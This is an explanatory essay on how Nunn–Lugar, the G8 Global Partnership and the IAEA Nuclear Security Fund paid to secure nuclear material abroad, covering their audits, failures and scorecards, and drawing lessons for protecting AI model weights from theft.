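# Paying for security abroad: Nunn–Lugar, the G8 Global Partnership and the IAEA Nuclear Security Fund as models for protecting AI model weights

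## Why would one country pay to secure dangerous things in another?

Since 1991 a group of wealthy states, led by the United States, has paid to protect, remove or destroy weapons and weapons material in other countries. It has paid for fences, alarms and armoured doors at Russian nuclear laboratories, the scrapping of missiles and the training of border guards. Such help can be called funded security assistance, which means money, equipment, services or training that one or more states provide so that another can deal with dangerous material on its own soil. The best-known arrangements are the US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme (or Nunn–Lugar, after the two senators who proposed it), the Global Partnership of the Group of Eight (G8) industrial powers, and the Nuclear Security Fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear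 plants. The files that contain powerful AI models are a newer kind of valuable and dangerous thing, and they raise the same question of who should pay when the keeper cannot.

### Fissile material

A material is fissile if slow neutrons can split its nuclei. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, so the splitting sustains itself when enough material is in one place. The fissile material in a bomb is highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is 20% or more in HEU and typically 90% or more in weapons-grade uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a reactor, and chemical plants then separate it from the spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' online guide *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, revised 2024) puts world stocks in 2024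 at 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium.

The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to RECNA, a nuclear-abolition research centre at Nagasaki University. A thousandth of the world's separated plutonium would therefore be enough for more than sixty weapons. Making the material is the hard part. Matthew Weinzierl, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, pointed out in *The Cost of Living*, a 2004 essay in The National Interest, that terrorists cannot produce it without a state's support, so they have to steal it or buy it from a thief.

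The material for a bomb is small and easy to smuggle, so police and customs officers are unlikely to find it after a theft. Matthew Bunn (2006), in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles*, reckoned that the problem multiplies a thousandfold once the material has left the building. Bunn, who had advised the White House on nuclear security in the 1990s, concluded that the best place to stop nuclear terrorism is the store where the material might be stolen, and most later programmes rest on that conclusion.

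### What changed in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, with long-range missiles and bombers based in four of the new states, and enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium for tens of thousands more. In Bunn's account, the Soviet system for protecting all this made sense as long as the country stayed closed. Nuclear workers lived better than almost anyone else, and the KGB watched them. A thief could neither leave the country nor meet a foreign buyer unobserved. Engineers had designed the defences to keep Western spies out and gave little thought to employees stealing nuclear material.

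Then the borders opened, the security services weakened, and nuclear workers went without pay for months. American laboratory experts who visited Russian sites between 1992 and 1994 found fences with holes in them and uranium in lockers behind padlocks that a bolt-cutter could open in seconds. Most buildings had no sensor to sound an alarm if someone walked out with plutonium. Many seals were wax or clay, and any worker with an authorised stamp could break one and make another. Soviet accountants had set up the ledgers to check production quotas, and many plants wrote off as waste any difference between what went in and what came out, so the records would not show a theft.

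Thefts followed. In 1992 a worker at the Luch plant in Podolsk stole 1.5 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, and nobody noticed. In 1993 a naval officer walked through a gap in a fence, snapped a padlock and left with several kilograms of nuclear material. The military prosecutor remarked that potatoes were better guarded. In 1994 police found nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague, and plutonium turned up in Munich on a flight from Moscow. German intelligence had arranged the Munich deal as a sting, so that case is better evidence of willing sellers than of real buyers. Every haul for which Bunn gives a weight falls far short of the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure. The greater worry was that other material might have been stolen without anyone knowing, which Russia could not rule out from its records. The Prague and Munich cases also showed that material taken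 from Russian storerooms could turn up in other countries.

### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes them as essentially a single computer file. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the file avoids most of that expense. *Certified Safe* treats possession of the weights as equivalent to having trained the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which quotes work by the US research institute RAND, makes the narrower claim that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The narrower claim is better because running a very large model still takes specialised chips and people who know how to use them.

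Theft of model weights would harm others besides the developer. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a rival state that stole weights could wipe out years of a country's technological lead, and anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, then pass on the altered copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that these people would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains developers, but notes that no weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Estimates of the damage therefore rest on reasoning, whereas thefts of uranium came to light within the first few years of the nuclear security programmes. Another difference is that a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.

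### The economic argument

Whoever holds dangerous material pays the full cost of guarding it, but if someone steals it, most of the damage may fall on people in other countries. Economists call harm that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality, and they expect holders in this position to spend too little on security, even if they are competent and acting in good faith.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a theft would cost the world $100 billion, and 2% of that, or $2 billion, would fall on the host state, where the material is kept. A security upgrade costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.15 percentage points.

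- The world as a whole gains 0.0015 × $100 billion = $150 million a year, thirty times the cost.
- The host gains 0.0015 × $2 billion = $3 million a year, which is $2 million less than the cost.

A host government that counts only its own losses will turn the upgrade down, because it would cost more than the losses it prevents for that government. A state gains by paying the full cost only if *s* × Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the state's share of the loss, Δ*p* the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, *L* the total loss and *c* the yearly cost. In this example, the state's share must be more than about 3.3%.

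The same test applies to possible donors. A country that expects to suffer 10% of the loss gains $15 million a year from an upgrade that costs $5 million, so it should buy the upgrade even though the fence will be in another country. It would do better to pay only the missing $2 million, if it could count on the host for the other $3 million, but the host has an obvious reason to claim that it can spare nothing. A country that expects 1% of the loss gains $1.5 million and will not pay for the upgrade alone, so if the loss is spread thinly over many countries, each may wait for the others. This fits the history. The United States, which Weinzierl called the chief target of the most significant terrorist groups, was the first and largest donor.

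Weinzierl also did this kind of calculation with figures closer to a real catastrophe. He took the cost of a nuclear attack as $1 trillion and the chance of one as 0.5% a year, or roughly one in five over fifty years. For a country that wanted a 5% return, he estimated that a programme that halved the risk would be worth about $80 billion, and one that lowered it only to 0.4% about $30 billion. He put the cost of securing all the nuclear material in the former Soviet Union at about $21 billion. The $80 billion seems high, because a steady gain of $2.5 billion a year is worth $50 billion at a 5% return; he may have assumed that losses grow with the economy. Even without that growth, the $21 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the yearly risk by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. However, nobody can measure a risk that precisely, before or after the money is spent.

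A donor also has reason to spend abroad before it adds another fence at home, because thieves can pick the worst-guarded store of nuclear material. Bunn counted potential bomb material in hundreds of buildings in more than 40 countries, some of them with little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Nuclear security somewhat resembles polio eradication, which a review of Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, a book on goods that benefit every country, describes as depending on the weakest link because it fails if a single country fails.

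Poverty adds to the underinvestment that the externality causes. In *A Nuclear Security Fund*, a proposal for the Council on Foreign Relations, Emma Belcher observed that some governments lack the money for security, while others have problems they consider more pressing. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, for example, public health and civil strife come before border controls against smugglers. A foreign grant can make up for a shortage of money, but where a government has the money and prefers to spend it elsewhere, the donor has to offer something the government wants more than the savings.

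### Who ought to pay

Whether it is fair for the beneficiaries to pay is a separate question. In March 2002 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its governing board that financing nuclear security would benefit all states, whatever the size of their nuclear programmes, according to excerpts published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. *A Nuclear-User-Pays Model of International Security* (2012) argues that the few states that create nuclear risks should pay, as polluters do under many environmental laws, because everyone bears those risks. An expert board would list each state's nuclear activities, multiply the severity of each risk by its probability, and charge the state according to its share of the world total. The article accepts voluntary gifts to the Global Partnership or the IAEA fund as fair, but objects to obliging poorer non-nuclear states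 to help pay for dangers that others created.

Making each country pay to secure its own dangerous materials is sound in principle, but it would not have worked for Russia in 1992. Russia would have owed one of the largest bills in the world when it could not pay its own nuclear workers, and no one could have forced it to pay. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that states regard protection against theft as their own sovereign responsibility, and that the IAEA has no legal authority over it, though it helps when asked. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 obliges states to take "appropriate effective" measures, but compliance varies widely. Outsiders who cannot compel a host can try to persuade it or offer to pay, and in the early 1990s paying was quicker.

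Donors have also had other motives. A government may contribute because a powerful ally has asked it to, or because it wants business for its own firms. When Congress approved the first US programme, it told officials to "buy American" as far as feasible. Payment also gives the donor a reason to visit the recipient's sites, and Russian security officials came to believe that Washington's main motive was the chance to spy.

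There are three standard objections to such aid. Money is fungible, so a government that saves on fences can spend more on missiles. Michael Jasinski of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported this fear among American critics around 2002. The recipient may also be able to pay for its own security, as Russia could by 2013 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a 2015 briefing for US legislators. And aid can reward neglect, because a state that expects foreigners to mend its fences has less reason to mend them itself. On the first objection, the worked example helps to show that a grant frees money for missiles only to the extent that the host would otherwise have bought the upgrade itself.

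### Three ways to organise the money

The US Congress created Cooperative Threat Reduction in November 1991 to help the collapsing Soviet Union and its successor states secure and destroy their weapons of mass destruction. In 2002 the G8 leaders launched the Global Partnership to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for preventing the spread of such weapons and the materials for them. The IAEA opened its Nuclear Security Fund the same year to collect voluntary contributions for helping states that ask.

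| | Who pays | Who decides | Who delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | The United States, at first from the defence budget alone and later through several departments | Congress sets purposes and conditions; the departments choose projects and negotiate them with the host | Mostly US companies and national laboratories, with local partners |
| Global Partnership | Each member from its own budget: the United States pledged $10 billion and the other seven promised to match it | Each donor, in agreement with the recipient | The donor's agencies and the contractors they hire |
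| Nuclear Security Fund | States that choose to give, and occasionally private donors | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves a plan for several years; states ask for help; donors may attach conditions | IAEA staff and the experts they engage |

The IAEA's member states disagreed in 2002 over how to finance the new work, and the Board compromised on voluntary contributions, as the IAEA reported that year. The waiting game in the worked example followed, with countries pledging small sums. The IAEA announced early pledges that included $1 million from the United States, $500,000 from Japan and €14,000 from Slovenia, against an estimated need of $12 million a year.

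The arrangements also differ in how openly donors influence the work. Formally, the IAEA's members set priorities together, and its Board approved the plan for 2022–2025 in September 2021 (IAEA 2025). But governments that give voluntarily can also choose what their money funds. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, warns that dependence on such money can give donors disproportionate influence over the Agency's priorities. In a bilateral programme the donor's influence is open, and the host protects itself through its right to refuse. Russian negotiators refused in 1994, when Washington offered to repair the five to ten worst-protected Russian sites first. They saw this as showing possible spies their most embarrassing facilities while American companies took the money.

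## How did the Nunn–Lugar programme work, and what did it achieve?

### The 1991 law

Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, visited Moscow soon after hard-line officials failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991. He came home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that its weapons were a security problem for both countries. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a timeline produced with Harvard's Belfer Center (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017), records that he withdrew his first proposal in mid-November because of strong opposition to aid for the Soviet Union. Nunn then recruited Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, and briefed sixteen senators over breakfast on the dangers of a nuclear state falling apart. Six days later the Senate passed their measure by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on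 12 December.

The law allowed the Defense Department to use up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, move and store them safely until then, and set up safeguards against their spread. Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister for atomic power, had asked Congress for that sum in October. He thought his country would need five times as much, $2 billion, for new storage alone if it was to dismantle 15,000 warheads in seven to nine years.

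Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend $400 million but provided no new money, so it had to take the funds from its operations and maintenance accounts. It had to do the same the next year. At first, the Pentagon spent little of either year's money. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a 2012 briefing for legislators, attributes the delay to policy disputes between American departments, Russian secrecy, and the need to settle legal terms with each country before work could start there.

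### From agreement to equipment

Those legal terms went into what officials called an umbrella agreement, a text between two governments that covered every later project. Russia and the United States signed theirs on 17 June 1992, and a reprint survives as *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), where SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement". Its main terms were these:

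- **Liability.** Russia promised not to sue the United States, its staff or its contractors if the work damaged Russian state property or killed or injured Russian personnel. It also took on claims by third parties against Americans doing their official duty. Disputes over contracts were the exception.
- **Tax and customs.** Americans could bring in any equipment the work needed without duty, licence or customs inspection, and could buy goods in Russia tax-free. Otherwise part of every grant would have ended up in the Russian treasury.
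- **Use.** Russia could not hand the equipment to anyone else, or use it for another purpose, without written American consent.
- **Audit.** American officials could examine how Russia used what they had supplied, "if possible" on site, and could inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended. The two sides still had to agree on the procedures.

American officials working in Russia also received the same legal immunities as an embassy's administrative staff. The United States promised no particular sum, because its activities depended on funding from Congress. The agreement ran for seven years, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

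These terms suited a government that badly needed help. Twenty years later Russian officials were calling them unfair, because Americans had extensive access to Russian facilities without giving Russians access to American ones. Russia let the agreement lapse in June 2013.

Under the umbrella agreement, the Pentagon signed an implementing agreement for each type of work. Each one named the responsible Russian body, listed the help on offer and capped its value, and the two sides usually raised the cap every year. The agreement on scrapping missiles dates from August 1993. Responsibility for it on the Russian side passed from a committee for defence industries to the Ministry of Economics in 1998, and then to the Russian Aviation and Space Agency, which did not own the missile fuel it was supposed to help destroy.

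The aid came as goods and services, which are harder than cash to steal or spend on new missiles. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the method changed. In 1992 the Pentagon mostly bought cranes, cutting tools and vehicles and shipped them over. Later it hired American companies to help take the weapons apart, and from 2001 five large contractors ran most of the projects with teams of subcontractors. The early purchases included simple items such as armoured blankets to shield warheads on trains, which cost $3.1 million, and security improvements to railcars, which cost $21.5 million.

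Delivering equipment did not guarantee that the recipient would use it. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead stores, but the Russian defence ministry, which had insisted on putting it up itself, reportedly made little progress. Inspections were supposed to catch such problems, but under the missile agreement American auditors had to give 30 days' written notice and could make no more than three visits a year, to no more than two sites at once. Congress also checked the Pentagon. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997) explains that a legal requirement led GAO's auditors to examine whether the department could say where its equipment was, what condition it was in and whether recipients had used it as intended.

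### Three states without nuclear weapons, and a scorecard

*With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Defense Department's official history of the programme, begins with the 43rd Rocket Army, a Soviet formation based in Ukraine and Belarus. It had 35,000 men and more than 1,300 nuclear warheads, a larger arsenal than the strategic forces of Britain, France and China combined. Nunn and Lugar, who wrote the book's foreword, ranked Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers, respectively, just after the Soviet collapse.

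Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised in 1992 to send their warheads to Russia, and all three did. American money helped Ukraine eliminate its rocket army and heavy bombers. In Kazakhstan it paid for sealing the tunnels of the Soviet nuclear test site, eliminating the remaining missile forces, closing abandoned biological weapons plants and helping to remove a stock of highly enriched uranium.

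The Pentagon kept a running count of such results, which Lugar liked to cite and which became known as the Nunn–Lugar scorecard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the last edition, dated 31 May 2013. These are its main entries:

| | Stock around 1994 | Dealt with by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
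| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The scorecard also lists 616 trainloads of warheads moved to safer storage or to dismantling plants, 194 sealed test tunnels and boreholes, and security upgrades at 24 warhead stores. The Pentagon reported progress as a percentage of its own targets, which makes the totals look more complete than they are. The 7,616 warheads were 82% of the target but 57% of the stock. Even if the programme had met every target, Russia would have kept about 4,000 strategic warheads and 78 bombers, because the programme was meant to help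 it carry out arms control agreements that left it a large nuclear force.

### What the scorecard proves

The military no longer deploys a deactivated warhead, but the warhead may still exist, with its fissile material inside, and someone has to guard it. The 7,616 warheads are therefore good evidence that fewer weapons could reach the United States on a missile, but weaker evidence about theft, which worried the programme's founders just as much. The trainloads and upgraded stores bear more directly on theft, but they too are counts of work done, and they don't show how likely a thief was to succeed before and after.

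The scorecard also doesn't show what Russia would have done without American help. Gorbachev and Bush had signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, four months before the Senate vote. It limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, a cut of about 40%, so Moscow had promised to retire many weapons before Congress offered to pay. When an American-funded disposal project collapsed in 2003, the treaty still required Russia to destroy the same rocket motors. When the umbrella agreement lapsed in 2013, Russia took over the remaining dismantling at its own expense. By then, much of the work remaining on the scorecard would clearly have gone ahead without American help.

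In the 1990s that was much less certain. Harahan reports that Russian requests for help increased after the rouble collapsed in 1998. By the middle of the decade the military's tanks for missile fuel were full, which slowed the scrapping of missiles because their fuel had to be stored. In those years the programme's main effect was probably to speed up the scrapping. Suppose, with invented figures, that Russia would have scrapped 100 missiles by 2006 on its own, and that American equipment let it finish by 2001. The programme would have removed no missile that Russia meant to keep, but all 100 would have been gone five years sooner, which could matter a great deal if the danger was greatest early on. In November 1991, though, Sergei Zelentsov, a Soviet engineer responsible for the security of nuclear weapons, told American negotiators that he doubted the help was necessary.

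Supporters make larger claims. William Tobey, in his foreword to the timeline he published with Budjeryn and colleagues, wrote that the cooperation "indisputably made the world safer". Nunn and Lugar credited the programme with making possible the arrangements under which Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their weapons. This is their strongest claim, because each new nuclear state would have been a lasting change, whereas a delay in scrapping Russian missiles would have been temporary. Money was only part of the reason the three governments agreed, though. When they made their promises in 1992, the Pentagon had spent hardly anything, and the US secretary of state had already toured their capitals to say that Washington would accept no new nuclear states. The United States had by then offered $400 million, which made the promises cheaper to keep. Nunn and Lugar conceded that it is "impossible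 to determine" what thefts or attacks the programme prevented.

According to the Congressional Research Service, sceptics in Congress argued from the beginning that the programme was foreign aid that did more for the recipients than for the United States, and that it would free Soviet money for new weapons. The scorecard can't be used to test the second claim, because it covers only what Russia took out of service, not any new weapons it built in the meantime.

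In a law for the 2010 fiscal year, Congress sought better evidence of the programme's impact by ordering the Pentagon to measure it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the result in 2012, twenty years after the first deliveries. They recommended that the departments first state clear objectives and explain how each would make the United States safer.

### The rocket-fuel plant

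The programme's best-known failure began in the early 1990s with a reasonable request from Russia. Many Soviet missiles burned a liquid fuel that Russians call heptyl, with a separate chemical, the oxidiser, to make it burn. Russia had to drain the missiles before it could scrap them, and it asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of fuel and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), an audit that the Pentagon's leadership ordered, describes what followed.

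At first the Americans planned to send eight mobile incinerators and 220 tank wagons. In 1994 they offered instead to have a company turn the fuel into an industrial chemical. The Pentagon signed a contract with the American firm Thiokol in April 1995 for a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A separate contract for the oxidiser followed in 1999.

Meanwhile heptyl was becoming valuable. The same fuel powers Russia's Proton space rocket, and in September 1993 Washington had signed an agreement that let Russia sell commercial space launches. Russia had stopped making new heptyl, so when Proton launches increased in 1996, officials decided to clean and reuse the old missile fuel. Between 1995 and mid-2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which burned about 12,500 tonnes. Engine tests may have used a good deal more.

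The Russian defence ministry owned the fuel and sold it to the rocket's manufacturer. The space agency was the Americans' official partner, and its manager for the plant said he had learned of the sales only in December 2001. He put three-quarters of the blame on the defence ministry and the rest on his own agency. The auditors did not ask the ministry for its account. American officials first heard hints in January 2002. In February, with the plant due to open in July, a Russian official confirmed by telephone that the tanks were almost empty.

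In May, a space agency director explained in writing that the plant should have started work by the end of 1997 but still had no certificate to operate by 2002. Russia, the director wrote, had found it hard to inform its partner properly in such an uncertain situation. In a later meeting, however, the same director said that the delays had little influence on the decision to use the fuel for launches.

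The auditors put most of the responsibility on the American side. No agreement obliged Russia to deliver any fuel to the plant or provided a remedy if it did not. The Pentagon had no right to measure what was in the tanks, and its officials said they had never asked for one. Inspectors visited the American-supplied containers three times between 1996 and 1999, and not at all after June 1999, when a renewal of the umbrella agreement left the audit procedures to further talks that never took place. On two of the visits they found containers holding the wrong chemical. They could not open the containers safely, so they compared serial numbers with a list and relied on their Russian hosts to tell them what was inside.

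Russian officials had also warned the Pentagon in December 1992 that they would use some of the fuel for space launches, though they estimated the amount at only 3,000 tonnes. The project's risk assessments did not include this.

The size of the losses depends on what one counts. The Pentagon spent $95.5 million on designing and building the two plants, $85.4 million of it on the fuel plant, and at least $41.7 million more on railcars, containers and transport. *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs* (Steensma, 2003), testimony to Congress by one of the Inspector General's senior auditors, puts the Pentagon's total commitment at $164.5 million. The idle fuel plant cost more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain while officials debated what to do with it. In February 2003 the Pentagon decided to dismantle it and sell what it could. The most valuable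 parts were expected to fetch about $3 million.

The episode did little harm to disarmament, because the fuel was removed from the missiles and used in space rockets. But the United States had paid to move fuel that Russia then sold, and had built a plant to destroy fuel that Russia had good reason to keep.

### The rocket-motor plant

A second project failed a year later over a plot of land. Some Russian missiles use solid fuel, which workers cannot drain. In April 1997 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract for a plant that would burn the fuel out of 916 rocket motors in a closed building by the end of 2002. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) shows that the experts who judged the bids at first rated most of the company's proposal as high risk, because nobody had used the process at production scale.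 They also warned that environmental permits in Russia might take much longer and cost more than the company expected.

Environmental concerns drove the planned missile-motor disposal plant out of Perm in 1998. It moved to Votkinsk, in Russia's Udmurt Republic, where local opposition was at least as strong. In January 2003 Russia told the Pentagon that it could not provide the land. By then the United States had spent $99.7 million, including $92 million on the original contract. The agreement with Russia did not cover the plant or specify who should obtain the land for it. Auditors expected the Pentagon to need another $44.9 million for temporary missile storage and better Russian equipment to burn the motors.

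The two failures together cost $195 million, about 4% of the $5.1 billion that Congress had provided for the Pentagon's programme up to 2003. That is not an outrageous failure rate for construction in a chaotic country. But both failures were avoidable, and both happened because the Pentagon relied on Russia to supply something, fuel in one case and land in the other, without getting a binding promise. GAO found that key posts in the Pentagon office responsible for checking on the projects were vacant from 1998 to 2003.

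In July 2003 the Pentagon filled those posts. It divided each project into three phases and required a manager's approval before the next phase was funded. It met with the Russians twice a year to review each side's commitments. For the solid-fuel motors, it reversed its earlier method and agreed to reimburse Russia after the fuel had burned, which moved the risk of failure to Russia. Of 30 officials whom GAO questioned, 24 said that the changes had improved the work, though these were the people running the programme. GAO also found that the Pentagon never reviewed completed projects, so although its scorecard could record that a job was done, the department had no regular way to judge whether it had been worth doing.

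### Spending and the move beyond the former Soviet Union

Congress authorised $400 million a year for the Pentagon's programme until the 1995 fiscal year. In 1996 a new Republican majority in the House wanted to halve the budget, but the two chambers settled on $300 million. Total government funding still grew, because the Energy and State departments began to pay for some of the work from their own budgets. The Pentagon's share then moved between about $350 million and $520 million a year, and reached roughly $8.8 billion from 1992 to 2012. By then the three departments together had received more than $13 billion for work in the former Soviet Union.

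All agencies together spent about $1.65 billion worldwide in 2013, $1.59 billion in 2014 and $1.25 billion in 2015, according to a 2015 Congressional Research Service briefing. The Pentagon's own programme fell from $581.5 million in 2014 to $365.1 million in 2015, and Congress authorised $358.5 million for 2016. Much of the fall came from the end of missile and chemical weapons work in Russia, and some came from projects that were nearly complete elsewhere, such as a surveillance network on Jordan's borders. A smaller budget can therefore be a sign of success, as officials argued at the time, although critics wanted the savings spent on countering new threats.

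Efforts to extend the programme beyond the former Soviet Union had begun a decade earlier. In 2002 Lugar proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $50 million outside the region, but members of the House blocked him. They agreed the next year, on condition that the money went only to short-term projects. The first was in Albania, which in 2004 accepted help to destroy its chemical weapons. Congress dropped the short-term condition for the 2008 fiscal year and later allowed the Pentagon to accept contributions from other governments. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

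The programme could work only with a government's consent, which limited what it could do in Syria. While the Syrian government kept its chemical weapons during the civil war, the United States could do little more than help neighbouring countries watch their borders. Officials thought seizing the weapons would probably require ground troops. In September 2013 the government agreed to give them up, and the United States then helped destroy them outside the country.

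Most of the newer work is biological. Almost 60% of the Pentagon's request for 2016 was for securing laboratories that hold dangerous germs, training their staff and watching for disease outbreaks, especially in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. By 2022 the programme was working with more than 30 countries and had helped build or renovate more than 100 laboratories and storage sites. Border and coastal security in the Middle East and Southeast Asia made up much of the rest.

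Success is harder to count in this kind of work, such as training laboratory technicians, than in dismantling submarines. The State Department rates a country's export controls with a 419-point survey and repeats it to see whether American help has made a difference. For laboratories, the final Nunn–Lugar scorecard gives only the number secured, 47 against a target of 82. The number of secured laboratories can also fall. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia seized two Ukrainian laboratories in 2014 that the programme had upgraded, and it has since cited the American work on laboratory safety as proof of a secret weapons programme.

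## Did security installed at Russian nuclear sites last after American funding ended?

Security at Russian nuclear sites was much better at the end of 2014, when Russia stopped most American help, than in 1993, and Russian staff had become better at maintaining it. How much of it still works is uncertain, because the Americans who used to check can no longer visit. The best clues come from two earlier cases, one in Russia and one in Belarus, in which American experts returned after several years away to inspect what they had installed.

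### Stronger doors first, computers later

The US Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began working with the Russian government on the security of fissile material in 1993. In 1995 it took over the lead from the Pentagon and set up the Material Protection, Control and Accounting programme. Teams from the laboratories whose experts had made the first visits in 1992 worked out what each site needed and carried out the upgrades.

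The programme's name covers three kinds of defence. Protection means fences, metal doors and cameras. Control means badges that keep unauthorised people out of rooms, and seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Accounting means instruments that measure the material and databases that record how much each building should hold. A fence may stop a burglar, but an employee can carry material out through the gate, and then only the seals and records will show that something is missing.

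GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes how the department worked in two stages. "Rapid" upgrades took six to twelve months. Workers bricked up windows and fitted stronger doors, locks and seals, and the site began requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually followed over the next 18 to 24 months. They included motion sensors, cameras, a central station where guards could watch the alarms, and a computerised inventory. Some buildings also had monitors at their entrances to detect radioactive material being carried out. The department might stop after the rapid upgrades where the material was of less concern.

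This order gave each building some protection quickly, but mostly against outsiders. The department considered insider theft the greatest danger, and most of its measures against insiders, such as barcodes on containers and inventory databases, came in the second stage.

The Pentagon began similar work in 1995 at the Russian Defence Ministry's warhead stores and on the trains that carried warheads. In 1998 the Russian Navy asked the Energy Department to help protect its warheads too, and was easier to work with than the rest of the ministry. By early 2003 the Energy Department had helped at 33 of the 36 naval sites on its list, while the Pentagon was still waiting for access to many of the sites on its own list. In January 2003 the US government generally ruled out help for bases where warheads were deployed with missiles or bombers, because better security there might make Russian forces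 more effective.

### What the money bought

The table shows the Energy Department's progress, as of the end of September 2006, at buildings that held fissile material. The last column subtracts the buildings where GAO found the work unfinished.

| | Buildings in the plan | Reported as "secured" | All planned upgrades finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear weapons complex | 124 | 92 | 41 |
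| Russian civilian sites | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Russian naval fuel stores | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Other countries | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 210 | 175 | 124 |

The department told Congress that it had secured 175 buildings, because it counted a building as soon as the rapid upgrades were complete. Of these, 51 were still unfinished, all in the weapons complex, the network of closed cities where Russia makes and dismantles its warheads. Two others were at power plants in Lithuania and Ukraine that had never held weapons-usable material. The department agreed that its measure might be confusing, then used it again in its next budget request. GAO objected to the measure again in a later review that covered results for 2010.

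By then the department had spent about $1.3 billion, including some $685 million on upgrades at Russian sites and $132 million on work in other countries. Most of the remaining $494 million paid for things that served many sites, such as armoured trucks, training for inspectors and the transfer of uranium to fewer buildings. The two departments together had spent another $920 million on warhead security and had finished 62 of the 97 sites in their plan. The Pentagon was responsible for 24 of those 97 sites, the same number as in its final scorecard in 2013.

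The total of $2.2 billion is about a tenth of Weinzierl's $21 billion estimate for the whole former Soviet Union. The programme never covered all the material there, but lack of money was not the main reason.

### Buildings the Americans could not enter

By January 2003 the Energy Department had finished work at 85 of the 110 Russian buildings that held naval or civilian material, but at only 14 of the 133 in the weapons complex, where most of the material was. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) attributes the difference to Russia's refusal to let American staff visit or start work at nearly three-quarters of the buildings in the complex. With few new buildings to work on, the department spent most of its 2001 and 2002 money on other work, including the upkeep of equipment it had already installed.

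The department wanted its experts to see the buildings because they had to check that the Russian design for a security system would work and later confirm that the equipment was in place. These visits would also show foreigners how and where Russia made its weapons. In September 2001 the two sides agreed which Americans could visit, how often and for how long, but this did little to open the important sites.

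The work progressed when the department accepted other kinds of proof, such as viewing some sensitive buildings through remote video cameras instead of sending a team. In 2005 the two governments signed a joint plan for 20 sites, and at a summit in Bratislava Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work on warhead stores. Russia then offered access to 15 more of them.

The joint plan left out two sites where Russia assembles and dismantles warheads. In November 2004 the department had shown senior Russian officials some of the most sensitive American sites, including Pantex in Texas, the only American plant that does the same work. It hoped for a return invitation but received none. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear agency, also turned down American help that required no visits, so keeping foreigners out cannot have been its only reason for refusing. The department believed that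 the two sites held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. If that means at least 200 tonnes, a third or more of Russia's estimated 600 tonnes lay outside the plan, and the department could have finished work on all 210 buildings without securing that material.

In February 2006 the department stopped measuring its progress by the share of material it had secured and began counting buildings instead. Whatever the reason, the new measure hid the biggest gap in the programme.

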